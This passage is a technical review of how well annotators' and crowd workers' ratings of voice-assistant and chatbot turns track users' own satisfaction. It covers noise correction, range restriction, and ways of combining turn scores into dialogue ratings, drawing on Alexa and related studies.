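*Would the Real Loneliness Please Stand Up?* gives some reason to try 0.7. It cites reliabilities of about 0.72 for single questions about life satisfaction and 0.75 for single questions about self-esteem. But those are opinions people have held for years, and a quick score for a weather report may be more or less stable. If the formula's assumptions hold, 0.5 is too low, because it gives a correlation above 1 in the last row. Leaving sampling error aside, the users' reliability on the RQ turns would have to be at least 0.59.

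For IQ, agreement of 0.20 between annotators gives three annotators together a reliability of 0.6 / 1.4, or about 0.43. Random error in the annotators' ratings alone could have reduced a correlation of 0.49 to the observed 0.32. Matching the reliability of three RQ annotators would take 188 IQ annotators.

Noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the schemes. If users' scores had a reliability of 0.7 in both halves of the study, the corrected correlations would be 0.92 for the other scheme and 0.58 for IQ. Users found the running score harder to give, so their IQ scores may have been noisier. But the reliability of those scores would have to be as low as about 0.28 to raise the corrected IQ correlation to 0.92.

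The same arithmetic can roughly predict how well new annotators would do. The three novices who tried RQ agreed at 0.75, so the average of their ratings would have a reliability of 0.90. If they judged the same thing as the experienced annotators and were only noisier, their average would correlate with users at about 0.73 instead of 0.76. A single novice would reach about 0.67. Lower correlations in a real test would suggest that the novices were also misunderstanding something.

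For the chats with language models, the correction helps less. The three crowd workers who rated each dialogue agreed with an alpha below 0.25, so the reliability of their average was probably no more than 0.5. Correcting for this would raise the 0.35 correlation for preference in the topic chats to about 0.5 or more, but it would also make the −0.28 correlation for style in the emotional chats more negative. Random error doesn't reverse a correlation, so if the negative correlation is more than sampling error, the workers were judging something different from what users felt.

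### When the correction misleads

A corrected correlation estimates agreement with ratings free of rater noise, which are never available in practice. The study of language learners therefore treats its automatic scorer's corrected correlation of 0.83 as an upper bound. The level of human performance to beat was about 0.62, the correlation between a single trained rater's scores and the consensus of all 80 raters.

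If a company will keep using three annotators, their random error is part of the method and should stay in the correlation. The users' random error should be corrected for, because annotators shouldn't be marked down when a user presses the wrong button. Correcting only for the users' error raises the correlation for RQ to 0.91 if the users' reliability is 0.7, and to 0.80 if it is 0.9. The researcher should report the uncorrected 0.76 next to either figure.

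Spearman's formula also requires the errors to average out to zero for every turn and the annotators' errors to be unrelated to the users'. Suppose a user who has had a bad day swears at the assistant and rates everything 1, and the annotators hear the swearing and lower their scores too. The user's temporary mood has caused errors in both sets of ratings, so the observed correlation is already too high and the correction would raise it further.

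Even when the assumptions hold, the reliabilities are estimates, and dividing by a poor estimate can give impossible correlations. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, gives an example in which the formula yields a correlation above 1, and proposes cautious confidence intervals for small samples. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, correlated two measures of how hard images are for an image classifier, separately for 100 classes of image. In 70 of the classes the corrected correlation was above 1 or below −1, and the largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero.

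Li and Ni recommend correcting only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper ends of their confidence intervals, which makes the correction smaller. This rule excludes publishing a corrected figure for the Alexa study, because the users' reliability is unknown. The IQ annotators' 0.20 might not meet the rule either, because the turns came from only eight users. A table like the one above is still useful for comparing the results of different assumptions.

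A researcher can measure users' reliability by replaying some of the turns at the end of a session and having the users rate them again. Users will remember some of their first scores, so the measured reliability will probably be too high and the correction to the correlation too small, which is safer than correcting too much. When 25 people went through the same scripted dialogues and gave different scores, most of the variation may have reflected real differences in satisfaction. Those differences count as error only if the annotators are supposed to estimate what a typical user thinks.

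Correcting for rater noise can also show that noise is not the main reason a correlation is low. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), a model's estimates of how safe a place looks in an image correlated with people's ratings at only 0.262. A single rating was very noisy, with a reliability of 0.138, but each image had 7.4 ratings on average, so a model could reach a correlation of at most about 0.74. Dividing 0.262 by that ceiling gives 0.355, which is still low.

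### How far crowd workers agree about satisfaction

The RQ annotators' 0.94 is unusually high. Müller and colleagues' results better indicate what to expect from crowd workers who read transcripts without much training. They recruited 124 native English speakers between December 2025 and January 2026 to rate their 200 film-recommendation chats. Each worker rated nine of the chats, plus a deliberately bad one as a check, and tried to answer as the person looking for a film would.

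Müller and colleagues removed seven workers who failed attention checks, missed the bad dialogue or answered implausibly fast. That left 117 workers and 1,053 annotations, about five per dialogue. These are some of the results:

| Quality | Reliability, one worker | Reliability, average of about five |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Usefulness | 0.28 | 0.67 |
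| Trust | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.22 | 0.59 |
| Rapport | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Humanness | 0.12 | 0.41 |

A single worker's satisfaction rating could correlate with users' satisfaction at no more than √0.30, or 0.55, even if the users' own scores contained no error. The limit for the average of five workers is 0.83. Reaching a reliability of 0.8 would take ten workers for satisfaction and 30 for humanness, according to the Spearman–Brown formula. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on single annotators, which seems right.

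They also report a stricter measure of reliability, which was zero for 17 of the 18 qualities. They attribute this to some workers being harsher than others. But the measure used in the table also counts differences in harshness as error, so by their own formulas the two should give similar results. A third statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.28 for satisfaction, close to the 0.30. The zeros more likely come from a problem in fitting the model, so the figures in the table are the ones to use.

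Ratings of the 18 qualities also fell into correlated groups. Besides the group around satisfaction and trust, one group included accuracy, usefulness, ease of use and three similar qualities, and another included user control, adaptability and attentiveness. Müller and colleagues attribute these correlations to a halo effect, in which a rater's general impression determines the answers to specific questions.

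The halo effect is a plausible explanation, but correlated ratings don't prove it, because a recommender who suggests good films may really be more trustworthy and useful. A better test would be to correlate one worker's satisfaction ratings with another worker's trust ratings for the same dialogues. One worker's general impression of the recommender can't raise that correlation by itself, though an impression that both workers share still could.

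Humanness, rapport, novelty, explainability and the adequacy of the interaction fell outside the three groups. Noise may partly explain this for humanness. Reliability was 0.41 for humanness and 0.69 for satisfaction, so the two could correlate at no more than about 0.53, unless the same workers' errors carried over from one question to the other. Noise is a poor explanation for novelty, whose ratings were as reliable as those for user control.

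The study has no ratings from the users, so it tests the reliability of the workers' ratings but not their validity. A reliability of 0.69 limits how strongly the workers' ratings could correlate with the users' satisfaction, but the actual correlation could be anywhere from zero to that limit.

### Agreement on the wrong score

Annotators who agree may all be making the same mistake, since they follow the same instructions and lack the same information about the user. Averaging more annotators' ratings reduces their individual errors but not the bias they share, which the Spearman–Brown formula includes in the true score.

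For example, suppose that each annotator's score is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the user's satisfaction, with a variance of 1; a bias that all annotators share, such as a liking for polite replies, also with a variance of 1; and the annotator's own error, with a variance of 0.25. Any two annotators' scores then have a high correlation of 2 / 2.25, or 0.89. The average of three annotators' scores correlates with the user's satisfaction at 0.69, and averaging a hundred raises this only to 0.71.

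A researcher who has users' ratings can check for this. If two annotators had nothing in common except the users' satisfaction, their correlation with each other would be

r_AB = r_AU · r_BU / users' reliability

where r_AU and r_BU are the two annotators' correlations with users. A higher correlation than this means that the annotators share something else. On Alexa, one RQ annotator would correlate with users at about 0.745, judging by the figure for three. Squaring this and dividing by an assumed users' reliability of 0.7 gives 0.79, but the annotators correlated at 0.94. About 16% of the variation on which they agreed would then be unrelated to users' satisfaction. If the users' reliability were 0.9, it would be about a third.

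The excess was much larger for the two small language models in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026). Their scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.28 and 0.34, and with each other at 0.53. If the human ratings had been free of error and were all the models had in common, the models' scores would have correlated at only 0.09. Noise in the human ratings could explain the 0.53 only if their reliability were as low as 0.18. Both models' scores were also too high, by about 23 and 10 points. This may be part of what they shared, since overscoring that varies from item to item would raise the correlation between them.

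After discussion, annotators in the search study agreed almost unanimously with each other but hardly any more with users. Chu and colleagues also noticed that a lone annotator with a lower score had a fair chance of persuading the other two. By one way of counting, the share of dialogue pairs that annotators ranked in the same order as the user fell from 77% to 72% after discussion, though a lone annotator's influence would be useful if that annotator had seen what annoyed the user. Researchers should calculate reliability from the scores annotators gave before discussion, because the formulas assume independent errors.

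Low agreement doesn't always come from bad instructions. *Human-Robot Interaction Conversational User Enjoyment Scale (HRI CUES)* (Irfan, Miniota and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which two annotators rated a thousand dialogues with a chatbot that listened and talked about animals. The annotators had a session beforehand to align their judgements, but they still failed to agree on how the user felt, even when the researchers reduced the seven-point scale to high and low.

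### A narrow range of quality

A narrow range of quality can also lower a correlation, even when raters make no mistakes. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 people with diabetes, in which waist size and body mass index correlated at 0.85. When the researchers divided the patients by body mass index, they found a weak correlation or none in the middle categories, and concluded that measuring waists was especially important there. Bland and Altman showed that the correlation also fell in every category in another population. People within a category differ less in body mass index, so it can explain less of the variation in their waist size. They conclude that a correlation depends on the population as well as on the two measurements.

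For annotators and users, the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose users' scores follow annotators' scores along a straight line, with the same scatter around it everywhere. If the annotators' scores become less spread out, the line and the scatter stay the same, but the part of the variation that the line explains shrinks. With *u* for the new standard deviation divided by the old one, the correlation becomes

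r_new = u · r / √(1 − r² + u² · r²)

Halving the spread lowers a correlation of 0.76 to 0.38 / 0.753, or about 0.50. Keeping three-quarters of the spread lowers it to 0.66, the same as the bus line result. The Alexa and bus line correlations could therefore differ this much even if both groups of annotators were equally good, provided the bus calls varied somewhat less in quality.

Speech quality ratings show how a narrow range of quality can lower the correlation. In *Beyond Correlation*, Ragano, Becerra Martinez and Hines (2024) tested PESQ, a standard automatic measure of speech quality, on 176 clips. PESQ scores correlated with listeners' average ratings at 0.84 across all the clips, but the correlation dropped sharply within the worst quarter and within the best quarter.

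Ragano and colleagues suggest leaving out pairs of clips whose ratings are too uncertain to put in order. PESQ ordered 96% of the remaining pairs correctly. Researchers validating turn ratings can't use this method directly, because usually only one user scores each turn. They could instead include only the pairs of turns that a user scored at least two points apart, as long as they report that pairs with closer scores were left out.

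A narrow range also lowers reliability. The annotators make the same errors as before, but there are fewer real differences to detect. *Meta-Analysis of Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* uses a formula for this that, turned round, becomes

new reliability = 1 − (1 − old reliability) / u²

If the RQ annotators' scores were half as spread out but their errors stayed the same, their agreement would fall from 0.94 to 0.76. Fixed labels for reliability, like those for correlations, don't account for this effect of spread. Müller and colleagues call values from 0.50 to 0.75 moderate and higher ones good, so their 0.69 for satisfaction is moderate. If the film dialogues had produced ratings with a standard deviation a quarter larger, and the workers had made the same errors, the reliability would have been 0.80 and counted as good.

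Noise and range often act together. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, calculates the highest correlation that a perfect predictor could reach, using the disagreement among the people who rated each item:

ceiling = √(1 − average error variance of the items' mean ratings / variance of those means)

This works when items have different numbers of ratings, though Cumlin suggests at least 50 items with three ratings each. An automatic measure of speech quality correlated with ratings at 0.873 over 2,500 clips, where the ceiling was 0.954. For the clean clips alone, the correlation was 0.621 and the ceiling was 0.816. Clean clips probably sound much alike, which would lower both figures. Dividing each correlation by its ceiling gives 0.92 for all clips and 0.76 for the clean ones, so correcting for noise doesn't undo the effect of a narrow range.

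### Assistants that rarely fail

On a mature assistant, most turns go well. Bodigutla and colleagues drew 30,500 turns at random from Alexa's logs and found most of them satisfactory, though they kept the exact percentages confidential. Suppose an annotator marks each turn in such a log as having worked or failed. Users' scores average 2.7 points higher for the turns that worked, with a standard deviation of 1 point within each group. The correlation then depends on how common failures are:

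| Share of turns that failed | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 0.63 |
| 5% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 0.26 |

The annotator is equally good at recognizing a failure in every row. A team that improves its assistant until only 1% of turns fail could repeat its validation, get 0.26, and wrongly conclude that its annotators had become worse. (In practice the fall might be smaller, because users probably give scores closer together when a turn works than when it fails.)

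The 0.76 correlation from the Alexa user study may also be too high for live logs, because users who kept repeating a failing request could have added many bad turns. If the study's ratings were more spread out than those in live logs, the correlation in live logs would be lower. Bodigutla and colleagues did not publish the spread of the study's ratings, so readers can't calculate how much lower.

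A researcher with access to the logs can do better by having the same annotators rate a random sample of live turns. Dividing the standard deviation of the live ratings by that of the study's ratings gives *u*, and the formula then estimates the correlation to expect in live use. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* notes that such corrections require a straight-line relationship with equal scatter around the line. Both conditions are doubtful with ratings that pile up at 4 and 5, so the estimate is only rough.

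Research on hiring shows how these corrections can go wrong. Employers see job performance only for the people they hire, who vary less than the applicants did, so researchers have long corrected the correlations between test scores and performance upwards. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* objects that few studies report the spreads needed for this correction. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, found that researchers had systematically overcorrected, and that the correlations were considerably weaker than the field had believed. A developer who attributes a low correlation to the rarity of failures should have measured how rare they are.

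Rare failures also make it expensive to collect enough bad turns by random sampling. The researcher can deliberately include more turns in which the assistant apologized or the user rephrased a request. The correlation in such a sample will usually be higher than in the logs as a whole, so the researcher needs to weight each kind of turn to match its share of the logs. Reporting the average user score for each annotator score also helps. If users give an average of 1.7 to the turns that annotators mark as failed, that average should stay about the same whether failures make up 25% of the turns or 1%.

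## From single turns to the whole conversation

Developers can use a weighted sample of turns to estimate how often an assistant responds well. Companies usually also want to know how satisfied users were with whole conversations. The obvious method, averaging the annotators' turn scores, can be inaccurate even when those scores match the users' own on every turn.

### Two dialogues with almost the same average

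*Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* uses a cab booking to illustrate the problem. A user asks for a cab to work, and the system asks when. The user says eight tomorrow morning, and the system quotes $50 and asks for confirmation. The user tells it to cancel, but the system confirms the booking and charges the user's card. The turns score 5, 5 and 1, an average of 3.7, but the dialogue as a whole scores 1.

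The turn scores are reasonable. The first two responses were good, and the user might well have given them a 5 too. But the third made the first two worthless, and the RQ scale can't show how much worse this is than an ordinary failure. A response that fails to understand the request gets a 1 whether it costs the user $50 or plays the wrong song.

In another of the paper's examples, which is not a real conversation with the live system, a user tries to book a restaurant:

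| What happened | Annotators' score | Score predicted by a model |
|---|---|---|
| The user opens a booking app, and it greets them | 5 | 5.0 |
| The user asks for a table, and the system can't book that restaurant | 2 | 1.8 |
| The user names another restaurant, and the system asks what time | 4 | 3.2 |
| The user gives a time, and the system asks for the date | 4 | 3.6 |
| The user gives the date, and the system finds no restaurants | 2 | 1.1 |
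| The user says "ok", and the system doesn't respond | 4 | 1.0 |
| The user says "stop", and the system doesn't respond | 4 | 1.5 |

The user never got a table, but rated the dialogue 4. Here are several ways of combining the annotators' scores for the two dialogues:

| Way of combining turn scores | Cab | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Lowest turn | 1 | 2 |
| Last turn | 1 | 4 |
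| Average of lowest and last turn | 1 | 3 |
| Rising weights (1 for the first turn, 2 for the second, and so on) | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Actual rating of the dialogue | 1 | 4 |

The two dialogues have almost identical mean turn scores, although one went very badly and the other left the user satisfied. The lowest turn score matches the overall rating of the cab dialogue but is too low for the restaurant dialogue. The last turn score matches both overall ratings, but partly by luck. The restaurant dialogue ends with the user saying "stop" and the system going quiet, which is probably why the annotators gave that turn a 4. If the user had left two turns earlier, the last score would have been 2, and the booking would still have failed.

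### What turn scores leave out

Users can forgive an error that the system quickly repairs. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for the score of the Giants game. The assistant reports on New York's football team, the user explains that they meant San Francisco's baseball team, and the assistant then gives last night's result and the time of the next game. The first response failed, but Komma and colleagues consider the dialogue good because people also misunderstand each other and then clear it up.

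Other errors affect more than one turn. In Kiseleva, Williams and colleagues' *Predicting User Satisfaction with Intelligent Assistants*, a user planning a weekend makes six successful requests about weather, hotels and directions. The assistant then mishears the seventh and loses track of the hotels, so the user has to start the search again. Kiseleva and colleagues argue that satisfaction with such a dialogue can't be reduced to satisfaction with each request. They had 60 participants rate parts of their tasks as well as the whole, but they did not analyze the ratings of the parts, so they support the argument only with examples and their reading of an assistant's logs. The argument also matters less for simple interactions. Between 50 and 55% of the interactions in those logs had a single task, usually with one request and one answer, and for these the turn and dialogue ratings should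 be nearly the same.

A correlation for turns therefore covers only part of the distance from annotators to users' overall satisfaction. Suppose the annotators' average for a dialogue says nothing about the user's overall rating beyond what the user's own turn scores would say. Then

r(annotators' turns, dialogue rating) = r(annotators' turns, user's turns) · r(user's turns, dialogue rating)

If the first correlation on the right is 0.76, as for single RQ turns, and the second is 0.7, annotators' averages would correlate with users' dialogue ratings at only 0.53. The 0.7 is hypothetical, and a study that validates only turn ratings can't provide the actual value.

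### The Alexa experiments

In 2019, Bodigutla and colleagues used the 1,042 dialogue ratings from their ten users to test whether turn ratings help predict how users rate whole dialogues. They trained four kinds of model to predict the dialogue ratings from logged information such as the speech recognizer's confidence scores and how often the user interrupted. They then retrained each model with the dialogue's average turn rating as an added input. The turn ratings came from another model, trained to predict RQ annotators' ratings.

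| Type of model | Accuracy without turn ratings | Accuracy with them | Correlation without | Correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso (a simple linear model) | 0.73 ± 0.05 | 0.78 ± 0.07 | 0.45 ± 0.13 | 0.58 ± 0.11 |
| Decision tree | 0.64 ± 0.11 | 0.73 ± 0.06 | 0.31 ± 0.11 | 0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Random forest | 0.67 ± 0.06 | 0.71 ± 0.07 | 0.47 ± 0.11 | 0.58 ± 0.10 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.68 ± 0.05 | 0.79 ± 0.07 | 0.58 ± 0.11 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |

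Accuracy here is the share of dialogues that a model put on the correct side of the cutoff of 3. The paper's headline result is that adding turn ratings raised the accuracy of gradient boosting from 68% to 79%. But the linear model reached 73% without turn ratings, so the best model with them beat the best model without them by six points instead of eleven. The test set had only about 104 dialogues, so six points is about six dialogues.

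The correlation for gradient boosting rose only from 0.58 to 0.60, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Accuracy can improve more than correlation because moving a few borderline predictions across the cutoff changes accuracy but hardly affects the correlation. The turn ratings may still have helped despite the overlap, since both versions of each model predicted the same dialogues. Resampling the dialogues and calculating the difference between the two versions each time would have been a better test. Every model improved on both measures, which is mildly encouraging. But Bodigutla and colleagues split the dialogues at random, so the same ten users almost certainly appear in the training and test data, and the results may not hold for other users.

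The 2020 follow-up was much larger, with 3,129 dialogues and 20,167 turns. The team trained one neural network to predict both annotators' turn ratings and users' dialogue ratings. The network learned how much weight to give each turn, and combined the weighted turn ratings with a numerical summary of the whole dialogue. It also learned how noisy each kind of rating was, so that noisier ratings would influence training less. It estimated that the users' dialogue ratings were somewhat noisier than the annotators' turn ratings.

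| Model | Correlation with users' dialogue ratings |
|---|---|
| Baseline neural network | 0.43 ± 0.08 |
| The 2019 approach, with average predicted turn ratings | 0.63 ± 0.06 |
| Neural network with a better representation of the text, but no turn ratings | 0.66 ± 0.06 |
| Joint model of turns and dialogues | 0.70 ± 0.06 |

Most of the improvement the paper highlights, from 0.43 to 0.70, seems to come from the better representation of the text. A network with that representation reached 0.66 without using turn ratings. On one of the two dialogue systems in the study, the older approach did better than the joint model, at 0.70 against 0.65, although with 96 test dialogues this could easily be chance.

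The learned weights were also close to equal. In a 12-turn dialogue about films, equal weights would have been 0.083 each. The learned weights ranged from 0.073 to 0.090, with the higher ones mostly on the failed turns, and they lowered the average of the predicted turn scores only from 2.65 to 2.54. If the failed turn in the cab dialogue had been weighted above the others in the same proportion, the weighted average would still have been 3.5. That turn would need over half of the total weight to bring the average below 3. The network could not have recognized how badly the cab dialogue went from weights like these, though perhaps it could have from its summary of the whole dialogue.

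For the restaurant dialogue, the network predicted a rating of 2.3, while the user gave 4. Bad turn predictions may explain much of this error. The network predicted 1.0 and 1.5 for the last two turns, where the annotators gave 4 and 4, and applying the learned weights to the annotators' scores gives about 3.5. The paper instead attributes the error to the user rating generously.

The correlations of 0.60 and 0.70 are between a model's predictions and users' ratings, so they don't show how closely annotators' turn scores follow users' dialogue ratings. In 2020 the team had both sets of scores for every dialogue and could have calculated this, but *Joint Turn and Dialogue level User Satisfaction Estimation on Multi-Domain Conversations* doesn't report it.

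### Annotators' averages and users' ratings

Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022), in *What is wrong with you?*, did make that comparison, for an Alexa chatbot that discusses subjects such as films, music and the news. Users could rate the conversation from 1 to 5 when it ended. An experienced annotator later read the transcript, marked each response as appropriate or not, and rated the whole dialogue. Ghazarian and colleagues also used software to estimate how positive the user sounded in each turn.

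| Averaged over the dialogue | Correlation with annotator's dialogue rating | Correlation with user's dialogue rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator's turn scores | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Sentiment in the user's speech | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The annotators' turn scores somewhat predict how annotators will rate the dialogue, but they help very little in predicting how the user will rate it. The 0.50 figure may also be too high, because annotators who rate both the turns and the dialogue can let one general impression influence all their answers.

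Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that users may forget earlier parts of a spoken conversation, which annotators can reread, and that annotators who only read the transcript miss the user's tone of voice. The second explanation fits the better result for sentiment, which the software estimated from sound as well as words. Another likely reason is that appropriateness is only part of what satisfies a user. A dull reply about sports can be appropriate, but a user bored by ten of them will still give the chat a low rating. The 0.16 is therefore a poor guide to assistants that carry out commands, but it is a good reason to check how well annotators' ratings match user satisfaction with those assistants.

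The same paper introduces ConTurE, a public set of 119 written chatbot dialogues. Three crowd workers rated whether they disliked, somewhat liked or liked each response. Other crowd workers had already rated the whole dialogues for an earlier project. The mean turn score correlated with the overall rating at 0.45 (Pearson) and 0.48 (Spearman). Since different people gave the two ratings, one person's general impression can't explain the correlation. The turn ratings were noisy, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.31, so the underlying relation is probably stronger. But neither group of workers had taken part in the conversations. In the Alexa chats, annotators' turn ratings had a similar correlation with annotators' dialogue ratings, but a correlation of only 0.16 with users' dialogue ratings.

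The ConTurE turn scores had some of their weakest correlations with how diverse (0.23) and how inquisitive (0.20) the chatbot was. Diversity is hard to see in a single turn, because a reply that is fine by itself can become tiresome when repeated.

### Rating the whole dialogue directly

If turn scores miss so much, annotators could rate the dialogue as a whole. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2022) compared the two levels by having five crowd workers rate each of 40 film-recommendation dialogues. The workers rated three selected responses for relevance and interestingness. They then rated the whole dialogue on whether the system understood the user, completed the task, did so efficiently, and interested the user in an unfamiliar film. Finally, they gave an overall impression from 1 to 5.

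The researchers repeated the study with 200 dialogues and an added question about satisfaction with each turn, which Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2023) describe in *Understanding and Predicting User Satisfaction with Conversational Recommender Systems*. In both studies, they calculated how much of the variation in overall impressions the other ratings explained:

| Ratings used | 2022 study | 2023 study |
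|---|---|---|
| Turn ratings | 58% | 31% |
| Whole-dialogue ratings | 83% | 56% |
| Both | 84% | 61% |

Siro and colleagues conclude that turn ratings can't estimate overall satisfaction by themselves. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to turn ratings, because workers rated only three turns of each dialogue and answered the whole-dialogue questions just before giving their overall impression. In the 2023 study, they were also instructed to base that impression on their earlier ratings. The drop from 83% to 56% suggests that the smaller study's estimate of how well the whole-dialogue questions explain satisfaction was too high.

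One result from the 2022 study supports the point about recovery. Of the relevant turns, 96% belonged to dialogues that workers found satisfactory overall, but so did 43% of the irrelevant turns. According to their comments, this was because workers tended to forgive the extra turns as long as the user eventually got a good suggestion.

Komma and colleagues developed a more thorough scheme for Alexa, called Dialog Quality Annotation. Expert annotators read a dialogue and rate each turn, then rate how satisfied the user was overall. They also record how many goals the user had and how many they completed, how much friction there was, whether the system made sense, and what mood the user seemed to be in. Pairs of annotators gave overall ratings within one point of each other in 79 to 86% of cases, depending on the week. Random scores on a five-point scale would be that close about half the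 time, so this agreement is less impressive than it sounds.

The annotators' overall ratings correlated with goal completion at 0.86 and with friction at −0.81, but with the user's apparent mood at only 0.45. They evidently judged a dialogue mostly by whether the user got what they wanted. Komma and colleagues collected no ratings from users, so they can't say whether users judged the dialogues the same way. They preferred expert annotators because users' ratings are hard to collect and depend on things other than the quality of the interaction, such as the user's experience with the assistant. That is a good reason to use experts if the aim is to measure quality, but anyone studying whether novices are satisfied needs to know what novices think.

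More recent work also suggests caution about having whole dialogues judged by people who weren't part of them. In a study by Numaya and colleagues, crowd workers' judgments matched users' preferences poorly. In *GAUGE*, many of the conversations that the panel found satisfying had failed the task.

### Comparing ways of combining turn scores

Komma and colleagues also tested how well combined turn scores could identify the dialogues that experts rated 3 or lower. The turn scores came from a model that estimates the probability that a response failed, and a combined score of 0.5 or more marked the dialogue as bad. They compared this with a model trained on the experts' dialogue ratings. The results are F1 scores, which balance the share of bad dialogues that a method finds against the share of its warnings that are correct:

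| Method | 714 dialogues of familiar kinds | 105 dialogues about shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Rising weights | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Mean or last turn above the cutoff | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on whole dialogues | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The last turn's rating did better than the mean rating on the familiar dialogues, which averaged only 2.6 turns. It did badly on the shopping dialogues, which averaged 4.8 turns and came from a use that was not in the model's training data.

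The fixed cutoff of 0.5 probably makes the simple methods look worse than they are. When turn scores are averaged, a dialogue with one disastrous turn among several good ones will rarely reach 0.5, so a lower cutoff would have caught more bad dialogues. Komma and colleagues also report the chance that a method gives a random bad dialogue a worse score than a random good one, which doesn't depend on the cutoff. For dialogues of up to three turns, this was 0.79 for the trained model and 0.76 for the best simple method. The figures were 0.80 and 0.73 for four to six turns, and 0.84 and 0.69 for seven or more, although only 30 dialogues were that long. A company whose users mostly make short requests would gain little from the trained model.

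The comparison leaves out the worst turn's score, which is the simplest way to detect a single serious failure. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks about a delivery, asks what is in the package, and then asks for a notification when it comes. The system can't answer the second question. The failure scores are 0.05, 0.75 and 0.01, so the mean (0.27) and the last score are both low despite the failure, while the worst turn's score is high.

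But the worst-turn rule is also very sensitive to rating mistakes. In another example, a user asks the price of milk and then the price of organic milk. The turn model treated the second question as a complaint about the first answer and gave that answer a failure score of 0.90. Such mistakes are more likely to affect the overall rating in longer conversations. If a rater wrongly marks 5% of good turns as failures, independently of one another, the worst-turn rule will misclassify 14% of good three-turn dialogues and 40% of good ten-turn dialogues.

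### Endings and worst moments

The psychological research that Potteiger reviews suggests that users give extra weight to a conversation's most intense moment and its end. If so, a late failure should lower satisfaction more than an early one. Kiseleva and colleagues thought this was likely for their weekend planner, who lost the hotels near the end of the session, but they did not test it.

Komma and colleagues' good result with the last turn seems to support the idea. So do both of Siro and colleagues' studies, in which the last of the three rated turns had the most influence on overall impressions. But these impressions came from annotators, who had the text in front of them and didn't need to rely on memory. A simpler explanation is that the last turn of a task usually shows whether the task succeeded. Researchers could test the two explanations by taking dialogues that all ended in success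 and comparing those with an early failure to those with a late one.

Chu and colleagues found the opposite in their search conversations, where they did have users' own dialogue ratings. They paired dialogues from the same user, one satisfying and one unsatisfying, and tried to tell which was which from the turn scores. They weighted each turn by its position and got the best results when early turns had more weight. Weighting by position also worked better than weighting by a random number, so the improvement wasn't due only to having more settings to adjust.

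One possible reason is that a search user's first question is the most important one. The dialogues were also short, with about three replies each, and users reread them before rating, which would weaken any effect of memory. The study is therefore weak evidence against a recency effect in people who rate a voice assistant from memory. No result here properly tests the effect of the worst moment either. Chu and colleagues found that higher turn scores deserved more weight, but they suspected this was because annotators' low scores were less trustworthy.

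The choice of weights mattered much less than who had rated the turns:

| Source of turn scores | Pairs in the right order, equal weights | Pairs in the right order, weights by position |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 66.5% | 68.0% |
| The users themselves | 86.6% | 87.8% |

Guessing would get 50%. The users' figures are probably too high, because users rated every turn immediately before rating the dialogue, which Chu and colleagues acknowledge encouraged consistent ratings. Even so, better weights added only one or two points, while replacing annotators' turn scores with users' own added about twenty.

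The annotators' direct ratings of whole dialogues were no better than their turn scores. The dialogue ratings put 64.6% of pairs in the right order, and 69.0% after the annotators discussed their disagreements. Chu and colleagues recommend rating turns, which they consider more reliable than rating dialogues. When all three annotators agreed, they matched the user's exact score for 71% of turns and 62% of dialogues. But with the top two grades merged, they matched the user's score for 91% of both, so the advantage of rating turns is not large.

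### Learning from when users stop

Logs also show when the user stopped talking, but this is ambiguous, since people leave both when they have what they need and when they give up. Chu and colleagues tried to separate the two with a model in which a user continues only if they still have patience and are not yet satisfied:

probability of continuing after turn t = pₜ · (1 − sₜ)

Here pₜ is the probability that the user still has patience, and sₜ is the probability that they already have enough information. The chance of continuing is 0.18 both when pₜ is 0.9 and sₜ is 0.8 and when pₜ is 0.2 and sₜ is 0.1. A user who stops is probably happy in the first case and annoyed in the second, so the model needs more data than the fact that they stopped.

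The model estimates satisfaction and patience from the turns so far. Satisfaction depends on the turn scores and the length of the replies, with recent turns counting more. Patience depends on the length of the replies and on either the turn scores or how far the conversation has gone, with earlier turns counting as much as recent ones. Chu and colleagues fitted the model to when users continued or stopped, without using the users' dialogue ratings. They then estimated each user's overall satisfaction from the values of sₜ and the patience left at the end.

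With annotators' turn scores, this put 70.1% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.0% for the average weighted by position. With users' own turn scores, it reached 86.9%, slightly below the weighted average's 87.8%. Users' behaviour seems to add a little information that is missing from annotators' scores but already present in users' own. The model would need new parameters for a voice assistant, where someone who asks for a song normally leaves after one turn because the request succeeded.

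### Which level to rate

To find faulty responses, annotators should rate each turn on its own, because combining the scores would hide which response failed. The dialogue's overall rating doesn't matter for this purpose. A separate mark would also be useful for errors with lasting consequences, such as an unwanted charge or a message to the wrong person, since they get the same 1 on the turn scale as a misheard song title.

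A developer monitoring sessions has to choose which conversations someone should review. If most sessions have one to three turns, the developer can find many of the bad ones by using the mean turn rating and the last turn's rating together. For longer sessions, annotators should also rate a sample of whole dialogues, as in Dialog Quality Annotation, so that the developer can see which problems the turn ratings miss. The developer should set the cutoff on one sample and check it on another, separately for short and long sessions. If reviewing a good session takes little time, it is useful to add the worst turn's rating, despite the false alarms it causes.

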